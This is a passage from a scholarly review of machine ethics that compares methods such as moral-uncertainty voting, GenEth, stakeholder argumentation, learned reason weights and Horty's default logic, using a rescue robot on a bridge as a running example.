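Ecoffet and Lehman connect this to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a voting method leaves nothing to chance, never picks an option when every voter prefers the same alternative, and never depends on options that don't win. Arrow's theorem implies that such a method follows one voter's preferences. Designers therefore have to decide which fault to accept, and Ecoffet and Lehman do not claim that any one method is best.

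All these methods require the designer to list the theories, set the credences, and score every action in every state under each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. If an engineer could not program one ethical theory because philosophers had left it incomplete, these methods make the problem worse, because the engineer has to complete several. The credences represent uncertainty about which theory is right. To also represent uncertainty about what one theory requires, such as what a deontologist should do at the bridge, the designer has to enter each possible answer in the vote as a separate theory.

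### Learning from cases that ethicists agree on

People who disagree about ethical theories often agree about particular cases, which suggests starting from cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives a principle from ethicists' judgments. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, says which is better, and lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for a person's autonomy. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature and uses a whole number to record how far each action satisfies or violates each duty.

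One set of cases is about whether a car should take over from its driver. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and 1. The ethicist says the car should take control, so the program learns that a gain of 2 in lane-keeping can justify a loss of 2 in autonomy. In another case, the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, and the car should not interfere.

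GenEth begins with a principle so general that it ranks every action as at least as good as every other. It then raises the minimum requirements until the principle no longer approves any action that the ethicists ranked lower. If this also excludes an action they ranked higher, the program adds another clause to cover it. From six cases it learned that one action is better than another if any of these holds:

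- it does better at staying in lane
- it does better at preventing collisions
- it does better at preventing imminent harm
- it does better at keeping to the speed limit, and no worse than slightly worse at preventing harm
- it is at most slightly worse at staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

The program learned this principle instead of being given it in advance, and a reviewer can trace each clause back to the cases behind it. It learns clauses because Anderson and Anderson proved in earlier work that fixed weights for duties are not enough to capture how the duties interact.

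However, six cases leave large gaps in the principle. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and stay in lane. Taking control satisfies the first clause because it is better at staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone satisfies the third because it is better at preventing harm. The principle therefore ranks each action as better than the other, which in GenEth means they are treated as equally good. An ethicist could correct this by entering the case, but would first have to think of it. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle does not cover everything an assisted-driving system would face.

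The test of GenEth used 28 questions about driving, medication reminders, search and rescue, and whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Five ethicists answered each question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so the test is weaker evidence of how it handles new situations than the total suggests. The questions about refused treatment caused the most disagreement, but there was no question on which most of the ethicists disagreed with the program.

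Ethicists who work with GenEth don't have to say which theory they hold, but its design is based on the assumption that the moral difference between two actions depends only on how far each satisfies several duties. This is close to the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have a number of basic duties, none of which always comes first. A utilitarian could enter a single duty to increase happiness, but most of the program would then serve no purpose. Someone who thinks an agent's motive can make an act wrong would have to represent motives as a numerical feature.

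The other assumption is that ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson expect ethicists to agree more about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other, and they say machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This works best as advice about where to use machines. A hospital can leave questions about refused treatment to its staff, but a city that allows delivery robots on its bridges cannot be sure that ethicists would agree about every emergency.

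An agent could also learn from the public instead of from ethicists. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes training an agent on data about how people typically behave, with as few ethical assumptions as possible. This approach still assumes that typical behaviour is a good guide to right behaviour, which few ethical theories accept.

### Principles that people can share

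A designer can also aim for agreement from the start instead of hoping to find it in the data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. One route he considers comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who hoped that people with different outlooks could support the same principles for different reasons.

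A rule that a delivery robot should stop to save someone from drowning is a good candidate for agreement. A utilitarian can support it because saving a life matters more than delivering a package on time, a deontologist because there is a duty to help, and a religious believer because the person's life is sacred, so none of them has to give up anything. A rule for the blocked bridge is less promising, because the same reasons lead to different answers there. People might still agree on a broader principle, such as "protect life where possible", but it would be too vague to guide the robot.

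This approach also assumes that shared acceptance is what makes it right to give a machine certain principles, which is itself a moral view. Someone who is certain that most people are wrong about animals, for instance, has no reason to think a principle is good enough because most people accept it. Gabriel's proposal is about how to decide fairly when people disagree. One can defend it without choosing between consequentialism and deontology, but the defense still requires moral argument.

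The Jiminy advisor, which Beishui Liao and colleagues describe in a 2023 article, searches for agreement among stakeholders computationally. It represents the moral views of each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user and the legal authorities, as a set of norms. These norms produce arguments for and against what the machine might do, and some arguments defeat others. If a dilemma remains, Jiminy combines the norms of different stakeholders to see whether new arguments follow. If that fails too, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the situation.

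The mental health chatbot from the first part of this reference shows how combining norms can help. Suppose the clinic has a norm that a message announcing self-harm counts as an emergency. The law allows private information to be disclosed in an emergency but doesn't define the term. Together, the two norms produce an argument that the chatbot may report the patient's location, though neither settles the question alone. This argument can defeat the patient's argument for privacy.

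The stakeholders don't have to name an ethical theory, but somebody must decide who counts as a stakeholder and write each view as formal norms. Somebody must also decide in advance whose view prevails when the arguments don't settle a conflict. If one version of Jiminy puts the patient's wishes above the clinic's and another doesn't, the two chatbots may act differently for the same patient. Ranking stakeholders is the same kind of decision as ranking reasons, such as putting the rescue rule above the no-push rule.

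### Written guidance for a language model

A language model has absorbed a great deal of moral argument from its training text, so its developers can describe the character they want in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain any rules it does want Claude to follow. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them well, rather than "a fixed set of “correct” values".

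Anthropic describes its central aim as making Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. According to passages Rick Mossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, the company does not want to assume any particular account of ethics, and wants Claude to spread its confidence sensibly across ethical positions instead of adopting a fixed framework. This resembles the idea behind expected choiceworthiness, but it uses no credences, scores or formula, so it avoids the problem of units and the doomsday effect. However, a reviewer cannot look up how much a given view counted in a given answer. Mossart would like firmer guidance for a system that already influences business and society.

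The document may not leave the choice of theory as open as intended. "Virtuous" and "practical wisdom" are terms from virtue ethics, a family of theories that start from good character instead of duties or results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, places virtue ethics at the centre of the constitution and thinks this is wise. The vocabulary alone does not prove him right, since a utilitarian might also want a machine to have a good character because of the results, as with the no-push rule. But a designer who thinks morality consists of strict duties would be unlikely to have written the document this way.

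Guidance of this kind works only if the model can reason well about morality, and in more than one way. *MoReBench* (2025) tests this by grading a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, who weighted each criterion from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (essential). To check whether the criteria favour a particular answer, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

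The researchers tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the constitution. The models' reasoning satisfied about 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48 per cent of those for explaining how moral considerations bear on each other and making reasonable trade-offs. (The 48 per cent is the average of the scores listed for each model; the main text gives 41.5 per cent.) A machine needs the second skill when duties conflict. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only about 32 per cent of the criteria for helpful outcomes, because it tended to survey the considerations and recommend a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Failing to reach a decision in this way is a risk when a machine isn't committed to one theory.

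In another 150 examples, a model must reason according to one named theory. The average scores were 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. These scores don't show that models favour the first two theories, although *MoReBench* interprets them that way. A model that is better at utilitarian reasoning on request need not favour utilitarianism when nobody asks for it, and some theories may just be harder to apply. The scores do suggest that a model told to consider several theories would not apply them all equally well.

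A second language model did the grading, and its grades did not always match those of the human experts. Some smaller models outscored larger ones from the same company, possibly because the smaller models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more of the criteria. The published reasoning of commercial models is often a summary, so the test may miss what led to an answer.

### Neutral or independent?

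A method is neutral among ethical theories if it does not favour any of them, and independent of them if it works without anyone supplying a theory. A method can have one of these properties without the other, and people who want to avoid taking sides may want either.

Variance voting is meant to be neutral because it gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, but it can't work without theories. HERA likewise needs at least one principle before it can return a verdict. GenEth depends less on theory, because its ethicists supply only verdicts and features, but its scheme of duties suits Ross's ethics much better than utilitarianism. An extreme case is a robot whose only moral rule is the no-push rule. Its builder needs no theory to write that rule, but a utilitarian would object that the robot would refuse to push one person aside to save a hundred.

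Baum and colleagues claim that their agent is independent of ethical theory because it learns from corrections. Their claim can hold even if the agent's choice at the bridge matches what one theory recommends, just as a person can act as Kantians recommend when saving a stranger without having read Kant. The claim would fail if the judge who corrects the agent had to rely on an ethical theory to tell which facts are reasons or which reason takes priority.

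## Are moral reasons independent of ethical theories?

The case for building a machine on moral reasons instead of an ethical theory rests on two claims. The first is that people can act competently on moral reasons without holding a complete ethical theory. The second is that most ethical theories share a structure, in which facts count for and against acts and together determine which acts are right, and differ mainly over which facts count. If both claims hold, a designer can build the shared structure into a machine and specify later which facts count, without first deciding whether utilitarians or Kantians are right.

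Dargasz relies mainly on the claim about people, which is hard to deny for a case as simple as a drowning stranger. But people might follow an ethical theory without being able to state it, as fluent speakers do with rules of grammar. Calling people competent also assumes that their verdicts are mostly right, which is disputed only in hard cases. Dargasz accepts that a conclusive test of whether an agent reasons soundly would presuppose an ethical ground truth. She aims instead for justifiable and trustworthy behaviour, but admits that claims about justifiability still depend on what counts as a good reason.

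In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit argue that most moral theories can be stated in terms of reasons, and they restate two rival theories this way. For an act utilitarian, the reasons for and against an act are its consequences, and each reason is as strong as the consequence is serious. W. D. Ross's theory of several basic duties becomes a list of seven types of reason. Suppose you promised not to touch a cake and a starving child needs it. Ross would say moral intuition shows that the duty to help is more important here. In the restated version, the promise is a reason against giving the child the cake, the hunger is a reason for it, and the hunger is the stronger reason. Alcaraz and colleagues note that not all philosophers agree that most theories fit this form.

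### What makes a fact a reason

Dargasz lists four accounts of what it takes for a fact to be a reason for an act:

- It is appropriate to consider the fact when deciding whether to do the act.
- The fact helps determine whether the act is obligatory, permissible or wrong.
- The fact connects the act to a certain kind of end, such as a good or valuable one.
- Nothing informative can be added. A reason counts in favour of an act, and no more basic idea explains what that means.

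Dargasz calls the last account "reasons first". The label usually refers to a bolder programme, in which philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz try to explain all other normative notions, such as goodness and obligation, in terms of reasons. Some opponents think value or appropriateness is more basic. A designer does not have to take a side in this dispute, because Alcaraz and colleagues' restatement of the theories requires only that reasons exist and help settle what is right.

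Dargasz infers from this variety of accounts that reasoning with reasons does not depend on an ethical ground truth. The variety alone does not show this, because philosophers could disagree about the nature of reasons even if every account favoured some ethical theory. The account based on valuable ends suits consequentialists better than the other accounts do. A deontologist who accepts it has to explain how refusing to kill one person serves a valuable end when killing would save five. Still, under all four accounts a stranger's drowning can be a reason to help, so a robot's designer can install a rescue rule without choosing among them.

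Knoks and Slavkovik give a better argument by separating two questions. If someone asks why it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders, "because people are dying" is a good answer. If they then ask why people's dying is a reason to donate, the answer must come from an ethical theory. A utilitarian might mention the bad consequences of not helping, and a Kantian might say that ignoring the dying fails to respect their dignity. Both can give the same answer to the first question, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that explanations of what is right are often relatively independent of explanations of why something is a reason.

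Moral reasons are less independent of ethical theories when they conflict. Suppose a robot can reach only one of two drowning people, one aged 20 and the other 90. If the reason to rescue someone is the happiness they would otherwise lose, the reason to save the younger person is probably much stronger. If the reason is respect for their dignity, it is equally strong for both people. A moral judge who has to rank the two rescues therefore needs some view about why drowning matters. That view goes beyond what the utilitarian and the Kantian agree on, though it need not be a complete theory.

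### Reasons and rewards

Knoks and Slavkovik sort the main moral notions into four classes to match them to the parts of a reinforcement learning system. Here, the robot at the river illustrates these classes.

| Class | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic | obligatory, permissible, wrong | It is obligatory to pull the person out |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better | Pulling the person out is better than delivering on time |
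| Fittingness | appropriate, justified | Turning back because someone is drowning is an appropriate response, but turning back because they have brown eyes is not |
| Reason-related | reason for, reason against | The fact that someone is drowning is a reason to pull them out |

Deontic verdicts do not come in degrees, but the goodness of acts and the strength of reasons do. Since rewards also come in degrees, Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward cannot express a deontic or fittingness notion. It can express how good an act is or, with more difficulty, how strong a reason is.

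They also argue that morality needs a reward function separate from the one for the agent's task. Noothigattu and colleagues' version of Pac-Man doesn't meet this requirement, because its inferred rewards mix points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, and the system doesn't distinguish the moral part of a choice from the rest. The recent method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does better because each value has its own reward, so an act can be good in one respect and bad in another.

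But that method uses the same ranking of values in every situation. Saving a child from drowning matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Keeping a promise to drive a friend to hospital, however, matters more than sparing a child a scraped knee. No single ranking of "children's welfare" and "keeping promises" gets both cases right.

Knoks and Slavkovik recommend designs that explain what is right by citing the considerations that contribute to it, though they do not treat this as decisive. The reason-based agent is such a design. Yet their complaint about fixed rankings also applies to it, because its rescue rule outranks its no-push rule in every situation. Dargasz sees this as an advantage, since a morally trivial change cannot reverse the robot's priorities. That is a fair defence of ranking two rules that both protect lives, but it would be much less convincing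 for a ranking of promises and welfare.

### The concept and the formalism

So far the argument has mostly been about the concept of a reason, which is close to neutral between ethical theories. Even particularists, who think that general principles have little or no role in morality, can accept that facts count for and against acts. But the concept is neutral because it leaves open which facts are reasons, how strong they are and how they combine. A robot can't follow the instruction "do what the reasons support" until someone specifies these things.

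A machine therefore also needs a formalism, which is a way of writing reasons down and computing a verdict from them. Examples include numerical weights and Baum and colleagues' ranked default rules. Any formalism has to include a method of combining reasons, and people with different moral views can disagree about that method, so a formalism is not automatically neutral between ethical theories just because the concept of a moral reason is.

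### Facts that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects to general rules about reasons in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work. He is a holist about reasons, which means he thinks a fact can favour an act in one case, count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third. One of his examples is about a borrowed book. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. But if you discover that the lender stole it from a library, Dancy argues that having borrowed it is no reason at all to return it to them, not even an outweighed one.

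Atomists hold that a reason has the same direction and strength everywhere. They would say that the example misdescribes the reason, which is really having borrowed the book from its owner. Similarly, if the rescue rule makes a robot pull out people who are swimming safely, atomists can say this only shows that the rule should mention drowning. Holists reply that the improved descriptions will have exceptions too. Holists seem right about many facts, such as that a patient's location is private, but it is harder to think of a case in which someone's drowning is no reason to help.

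Jahn and colleagues side largely with the atomists. They say that what counts as a reason typically stays the same across contexts; harm, for example, counts against an act in both therapy and transport. On their view, new settings may bring new exceptions, but these extend the existing set of reasons without undermining it. Harm is a favourable example, however, because calling something a harm already implies that it is bad, and descriptions of what a robot's sensors can detect rarely imply such a judgement.

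Default rules allow exceptions, which makes them easier for a holist to accept than strict rules. But in the version that Baum and colleagues use, only a higher-ranking rule that calls for something incompatible can defeat a rule. A designer could deal with the stolen book by adding the rule "if an open library owns the book, return it to the library" and ranking it above "if you borrowed a book, return it to the lender". The robot would then take the book to the library, unless the library had closed for good. In that case the higher rule would not apply and the robot would return the book to the thief, even though, on Dancy's view, having borrowed it gives the robot no reason to do so.

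### One drowning person or five

A rule triggered by "a person is drowning" treats one drowning person and five alike. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek asked whether there is anything wrong with that. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He argued that the larger number is not in itself a reason to save the five, because each person loses only their own life and nobody suffers the loss of five. He suggested tossing a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

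Most ethical theories take the number of people affected into account in some way. For a utilitarian, five deaths are about five times as bad as one. Scanlon, who is not a utilitarian, argues that if the choice between saving one person and saving another is a tie, adding another person to one side should break it. Otherwise, the extra person's life would make no difference to the decision.

The bridge rules do not depend on how many people are affected, but they do not express Taurek's view well either. Suppose one person is drowning and five people are standing on the bridge. Because the rescue rule comes first, the robot crosses and knocks all five into the river. Taurek's argument is about whom to help, so it does not justify harming five people to help one.

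The GRACE architecture of Jahn and colleagues can apply a rule separately to each person. Suppose five people are clinging to a log upstream, another person is alone downstream, and the robot has time to reach only one place. The rescue rule then applies six times, and because GRACE does not rank applications of the same rule against each other, the robot may go either way. The 2024 agent chooses at random when its rules support incompatible sets of obligations. If a designer combined that feature with GRACE's separate applications and made both outcomes equally likely, the robot would in effect decide by coin toss, as Taurek proposed.

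By default, GRACE leaves the choice to the part of the system that pursues the agent's task. That part may consider the likely effects and go to the five, but the moral reasons do not require it to. A designer who thinks the moral reasons should require this can add a fact such as "more people are in danger upstream than downstream" and a rule that gives it priority.

### Many weak reasons against a strong one

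A strict ranking also prevents reasons from accumulating. If one rule outranks three others separately, it also outranks them together. Suppose a robot has promised to deliver a parcel by noon, and the promise outranks any small favour that would make the robot late. If ten people along the route each ask for such a favour, the robot refuses them all, as it would if a thousand people asked.

Some philosophers would welcome this feature in more serious cases. Scanlon imagined a technician who is trapped in a television transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that we should free him however many people are watching. A utilitarian who adds up pleasures and pains would disagree if the audience were large enough. A ranking that puts severe pain above disappointment gives Scanlon's answer.

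GRACE allows rules that combine several facts, so a designer could use them to make small reasons add up. Suppose any four of the ten favours should outweigh the promise. The designer then has to cover all 210 possible groups of four. Numerical weights make the task much simpler. If the promise has a weight of 7 and each favour a weight of 2, three favours total 6 and don't outweigh the promise, while four total 8 and do.

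But weights have the opposite bias. If each viewer's disappointment has the same positive weight, however small, and the weights add up, the disappointment of enough viewers will outweigh the technician's pain. Adding up weights for individual people also settles the dispute against Taurek, since five equally weighty reasons to rescue outweigh one.

### Weights learned from cases

Alcaraz and colleagues offer such a weighted formalism and illustrate it with another cake example. Your mother gave you a cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is sitting beside you. Your only options are to eat the cake or give it to her, and either of you would enjoy it. She stole a toy from another child earlier that day, so giving her the cake might seem to reward theft.

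Two more facts then come to light. Your mother releases you from the promise, and your niece sincerely regrets the theft. Neither fact is itself a reason for or against an option. The release is an undercutter, which reduces a reason's weight to zero. The regret is an attenuator, which makes a reason weaker, here by 2. (An amplifier would make it stronger.)

| Reason | Original weight | New weight |
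|---|---|---|
| For eating: you promised | 2 | 0 |
| For eating: you would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| For giving: your niece is hungry | 3 | 3 |
| For giving: she would enjoy it | 2 | 2 |
| Against giving: she stole a toy | 3 | 1 |

With the original weights, eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it. With the new weights, eating it scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you should give it to your niece.

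Undercutters handle the stolen book well, because the theft can cancel the reason to return it to the lender. A designer could also give Scanlon's answer about the technician by letting severe pain undercut the viewers' reasons. However, Alcaraz and colleagues assume that every reason has a default weight and that modifying facts explain any departure from it, a view they call moderate. A more extreme holist would deny that reasons have default weights. In a doctoral thesis, Streit develops a holist system for weighing reasons, uses it to answer philosophical objections to the idea of weights, and builds a learning agent on it.

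Alcaraz and colleagues' agent learns its weights from cases with known verdicts. The program starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It keeps the better sets, creates new ones by combining parts of two existing sets, and changes some weights at random, repeating the whole process for a hundred rounds. In tests with 50 considerations, the program learned from 200 cases and gave the correct verdict in roughly 90 per cent of 300 new ones. With 100 considerations, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

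The tests used artificial cases, whose verdicts came from randomly generated weights. They show that the program can recover weights when verdicts depend on them, but not that human moral judgements depend on weights in this way. The researchers also tried four formulas for how modifying facts change a reason's weight. Accuracy was between about 90 and 96 per cent whichever formula generated the cases and whichever the program used. Knowing the right verdicts may therefore not be enough to tell a designer which formula is correct.

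Someone still has to supply those verdicts, along with the list of reasons and modifying facts. Alcaraz and colleagues take both as given and suggest obtaining them with existing methods, such as consulting experts. Learning from cases means the designer doesn't have to choose the numbers, but the designer still decides which reasons and facts they are attached to.

Giving each reason a single weight also makes it hard to represent acts that are admirable but optional. In Alcaraz and colleagues' model, an option is permissible only if no other option scores higher, so two options are both permissible only if they tie. Running into a fire to save a stranger would then nearly always be either obligatory or wrong. Most people would reject that conclusion, though some utilitarians would accept it.

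*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a solution by the philosopher Chris Tucker, who gives each reason two weights. Its justifying weight helps make an act permissible, and its requiring weight helps make the alternative wrong. An act is permissible compared with an alternative if its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight. In Tucker's example, a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand and watch.

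Compared with saving the child, watching has a justifying weight of 500, because it avoids the burns, and a requiring weight of 0. Saving the child has 100 of each. Watching is therefore permissible in this comparison, because its justifying weight (500) exceeds the requiring weight of saving the child (100). Saving the child is also permissible, because its justifying weight (100) exceeds the requiring weight of watching (0). But going to the café also avoids the burns, so avoiding them does not justify watching instead of going to the café. The promise gives going to the café a requiring weight of 25, and watching has no justifying weight in that comparison. You may therefore save the child or meet your friend, but you may not watch.

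A designer who rejects optional heroism can make the two weights of every reason equal, which is the same as using a single scale. Tucker's formalism therefore accommodates more moral views than one with single weights. But it still adds the weights, so it remains biased against Taurek's and Scanlon's views unless the designer chooses weights that correct for the bias.

### Which facts the agent can register

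Rules and weights both require a list of facts. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that any sensible description of a moral situation has to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. If people are dying because they have no doctor, the average height of the available doctors doesn't matter. Other cases are more controversial. Dargasz's bridge simulation has no animals, and its people have no individual characteristics that could affect how the robot should treat them. She suggests adding animals and giving them a different priority from people.

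Until someone adds facts about dogs to those the robot can register, it cannot learn a reason to rescue a dog, because it has no fact to connect the reason to. A utilitarian who thinks that suffering matters wherever it occurs would call this a serious omission, but someone who thinks that only people have moral claims would not. Adding facts can be as controversial as leaving them out. A robot that registers people's nationality could learn to rescue citizens first, a rule it could not learn directly without that information.

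Dargasz explicitly assumes that propositions can capture everything morally relevant about a situation. She also suggests giving her agent some initial reasons that a wide range of ethical theories support. To keep the agent's list of facts as neutral as possible, a designer would instead have to include every fact that any serious theory treats as relevant, even if the other theories ignore it. The list would cover people's intentions, past promises and who caused the danger, as well as how many lives are at stake. With a camera, a robot may be able to count the people in a river, but it cannot tell whether one of them was promised help unless it has a record of the promise.

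## How reasons become obligations and permitted actions

Once a robot can register the relevant facts, it still has to use them to decide what to do. In Baum and colleagues' approach, a logic first works out which obligations the facts support, and a shield then removes every action that would break one of them.

The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty, who built it on earlier work in computer science by Raymond Reiter. It describes how reasons combine, whatever those reasons are. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) gives the example of someone who has arranged to meet Emma for lunch and on the way sees a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. The person has a reason to meet Emma and a reason to rescue Max, and a logic of reasons should explain how the two together lead to the conclusion that the person ought to rescue Max. It need not explain why drowning matters, just as ordinary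 logic need not establish which premises are true.

### Rules, scenarios and binding reasons

What Horty calls a fixed-priority default theory has three parts, written ⟨W, D, <⟩:

- W is the background information, which the robot treats as certain.
- D is a set of default rules of the form X → Y, where X is the premise and Y the conclusion.
- < is the priority order. For two rules δ and δ′, "δ < δ′" means that δ′ takes priority. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking.

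In the bridge example, b stands for "a person is on the bridge", d for "a person is drowning", n for "do not push" and r for "rescue". The no-push rule is b → n and the rescue rule is d → r. The arrow is weaker than the "if … then" of ordinary logic, because a robot can accept both the rule and its premise and still not draw the conclusion.

A scenario S is any selection of rules from D that the robot might act on. With two rules there are four scenarios: neither rule, only the first, only the second, and both. The logic tests each scenario by determining which rules would be binding if the robot adopted it. In the table, Prem(δ) is the premise of rule δ, Conc(δ) is its conclusion, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the rules in S, and ⊢ means "implies".

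| In scenario S, a rule δ is | if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| triggered | the background information and the scenario's conclusions imply its premise | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ) |
| conflicted | they imply the opposite of its conclusion | W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| defeated | a triggered rule δ′ ranks above it and calls for something incompatible | δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| binding | it is triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated | δ ∈ Binding(S) |

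A scenario S is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, that is, if S = Binding(S). These are the rules an ideal reasoner could settle on.

In the test for defeat, the higher-ranking rule must be triggered but need not belong to the scenario S. Otherwise the robot could escape the rescue rule by leaving it out of S. Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* uses a simpler test without W, but the test here needs W because "rescue" and "do not push" conflict only when someone is in the way, and W contains that information.

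Horty also adds a condition that Baum and colleagues leave out. If the robot adopts the rule A → A, the rule's conclusion supplies its own premise, so the scenario passes the test S = Binding(S) although nothing else supports A. Horty calls any scenario that passes this test "stable", and calls a stable scenario "proper" only if its conclusions also have outside support. The difference does not affect the bridge example, because every rule there leads from a fact to a duty and no duty supplies a fact.

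### Working through the bridge

Suppose first that someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, so W = {b}. Only the no-push rule is triggered, and nothing conflicts with or defeats it. It is binding in all four scenarios, while the rescue rule is binding in none, so the only proper scenario is the one containing just the no-push rule. If someone is drowning and the bridge is empty, the same reasoning shows that the only proper scenario is the one containing just the rescue rule.

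Next, suppose that both facts hold but the drowning person is close to the northern shore, where the robot can reach them without crossing. Then W = {b, d}, and both rules are triggered. The rescue rule ranks higher, but rank matters only when two rules conflict, so the no-push rule is not defeated. The scenario with both rules is the only proper one, because each smaller scenario leaves out a rule that is binding in it.

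In the hard case, the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water. The robot adds the statement that it cannot fulfil both duties, so W = {b, d, ¬(n ∧ r)}. Both rules are triggered, as in every scenario, and the rescue rule ranks higher.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | neither | no-push | rescue | no |
| No-push only | rescue | no-push | neither | no |
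| Rescue only | no-push | no-push | rescue | yes |
| Both rules | both | no-push | neither | no |

The first scenario fails because it omits the rescue rule, which is binding. The second contains a rule that a higher one defeats. The fourth contradicts itself, and since a contradiction implies everything, it implies the opposite of both duties. Only the third contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so the robot ought to attempt the rescue.

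### Without a ranking

Now remove the ranking and keep everything else. No rule is defeated any more, which changes the results.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | neither | both | no |
| No-push only | rescue | no-push | yes |
| Rescue only | no-push | rescue | yes |
| Both rules | both | neither | no |

Two proper scenarios remain. Horty illustrates this kind of tie with Richard Nixon, whose being a Quaker suggests he was a pacifist and whose being a Republican suggests he was not. The 2024 agent picks one of the proper scenarios at random. Dargasz keeps this random choice and compares the alternative to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot choose.

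A random choice gets the robot out of the deadlock, but the algorithm runs again at every step and does not make the robot keep to its earlier choice. As long as the conflict lasts, a robot without a ranking could start across the bridge, stop, and start again while the person in the water is drowning.

Horty gives two accounts of what the robot ought to do in such a tie, and both depend on extensions. An extension is everything that follows from W together with the conclusions of one proper scenario. The unranked bridge case has two extensions, one containing n (not pushing) and the other containing r (rescuing). On the conflict account, something is obligatory if it belongs to at least one extension, so the robot ought not to push and ought to rescue, although it cannot do both. On the disjunctive account, something is obligatory only if it belongs to every extension. Neither n nor r belongs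 to both extensions, but "n or r" does, so the robot ought to fulfil one duty or the other.

Baum and colleagues seem to have swapped the definitions of the conflict and disjunctive accounts. They pair the conflict account with "each" extension and the disjunctive account with "any", and Dargasz repeats the pairing. In Horty's 2012 book, *Reasons as Defaults*, the account that allows moral conflicts needs only one supporting extension. The names make sense only with Horty's pairing, because an account that required all the extensions to agree could never produce two conflicting obligations.

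The slip does not affect the robot's behaviour. Baum and colleagues say they adopt the disjunctive account. They describe the robot's overall obligation as fulfilling all the duties in one proper scenario or all the duties in another, which matches Horty's account of that name.

Conflicting obligations call for caution because they can imply absurd ones. Nair and Horty consider two plausible principles: that people ought to do whatever their obligations entail, and that if two of their obligations are consistent, they ought to fulfil both. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink. Then you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal, because meeting Sam entails that. If you also ought not to meet Sam, the two principles imply that you ought to throw Sam into a canal. Horty's conflict account avoids this result by never combining conclusions from different extensions, but a robot that simply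 collected its obligations and reasoned from them could still reach it.

### When a third rule applies

Baum and colleagues work through only two rules. With three, the same definitions can give results that few designers would want.

Suppose the robot can reach the drowning person by going south, where someone else is standing, or east, where a dog is lying. The robot also has a third rule, against running over dogs. The designer ranks the rescue first, not pushing people second and not running over dogs third. Presumably the robot should go east and run over the dog.

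The logic does not give that answer. Any two of the three duties are compatible, but all three together are impossible. Because no single rule contradicts another, no rule is defeated and the ranking has no effect. There are three proper scenarios, each containing two of the rules. Depending on which scenario is drawn, the robot runs over the dog, pushes the person, or breaks the highest-ranked rule by leaving the drowning person in the water.

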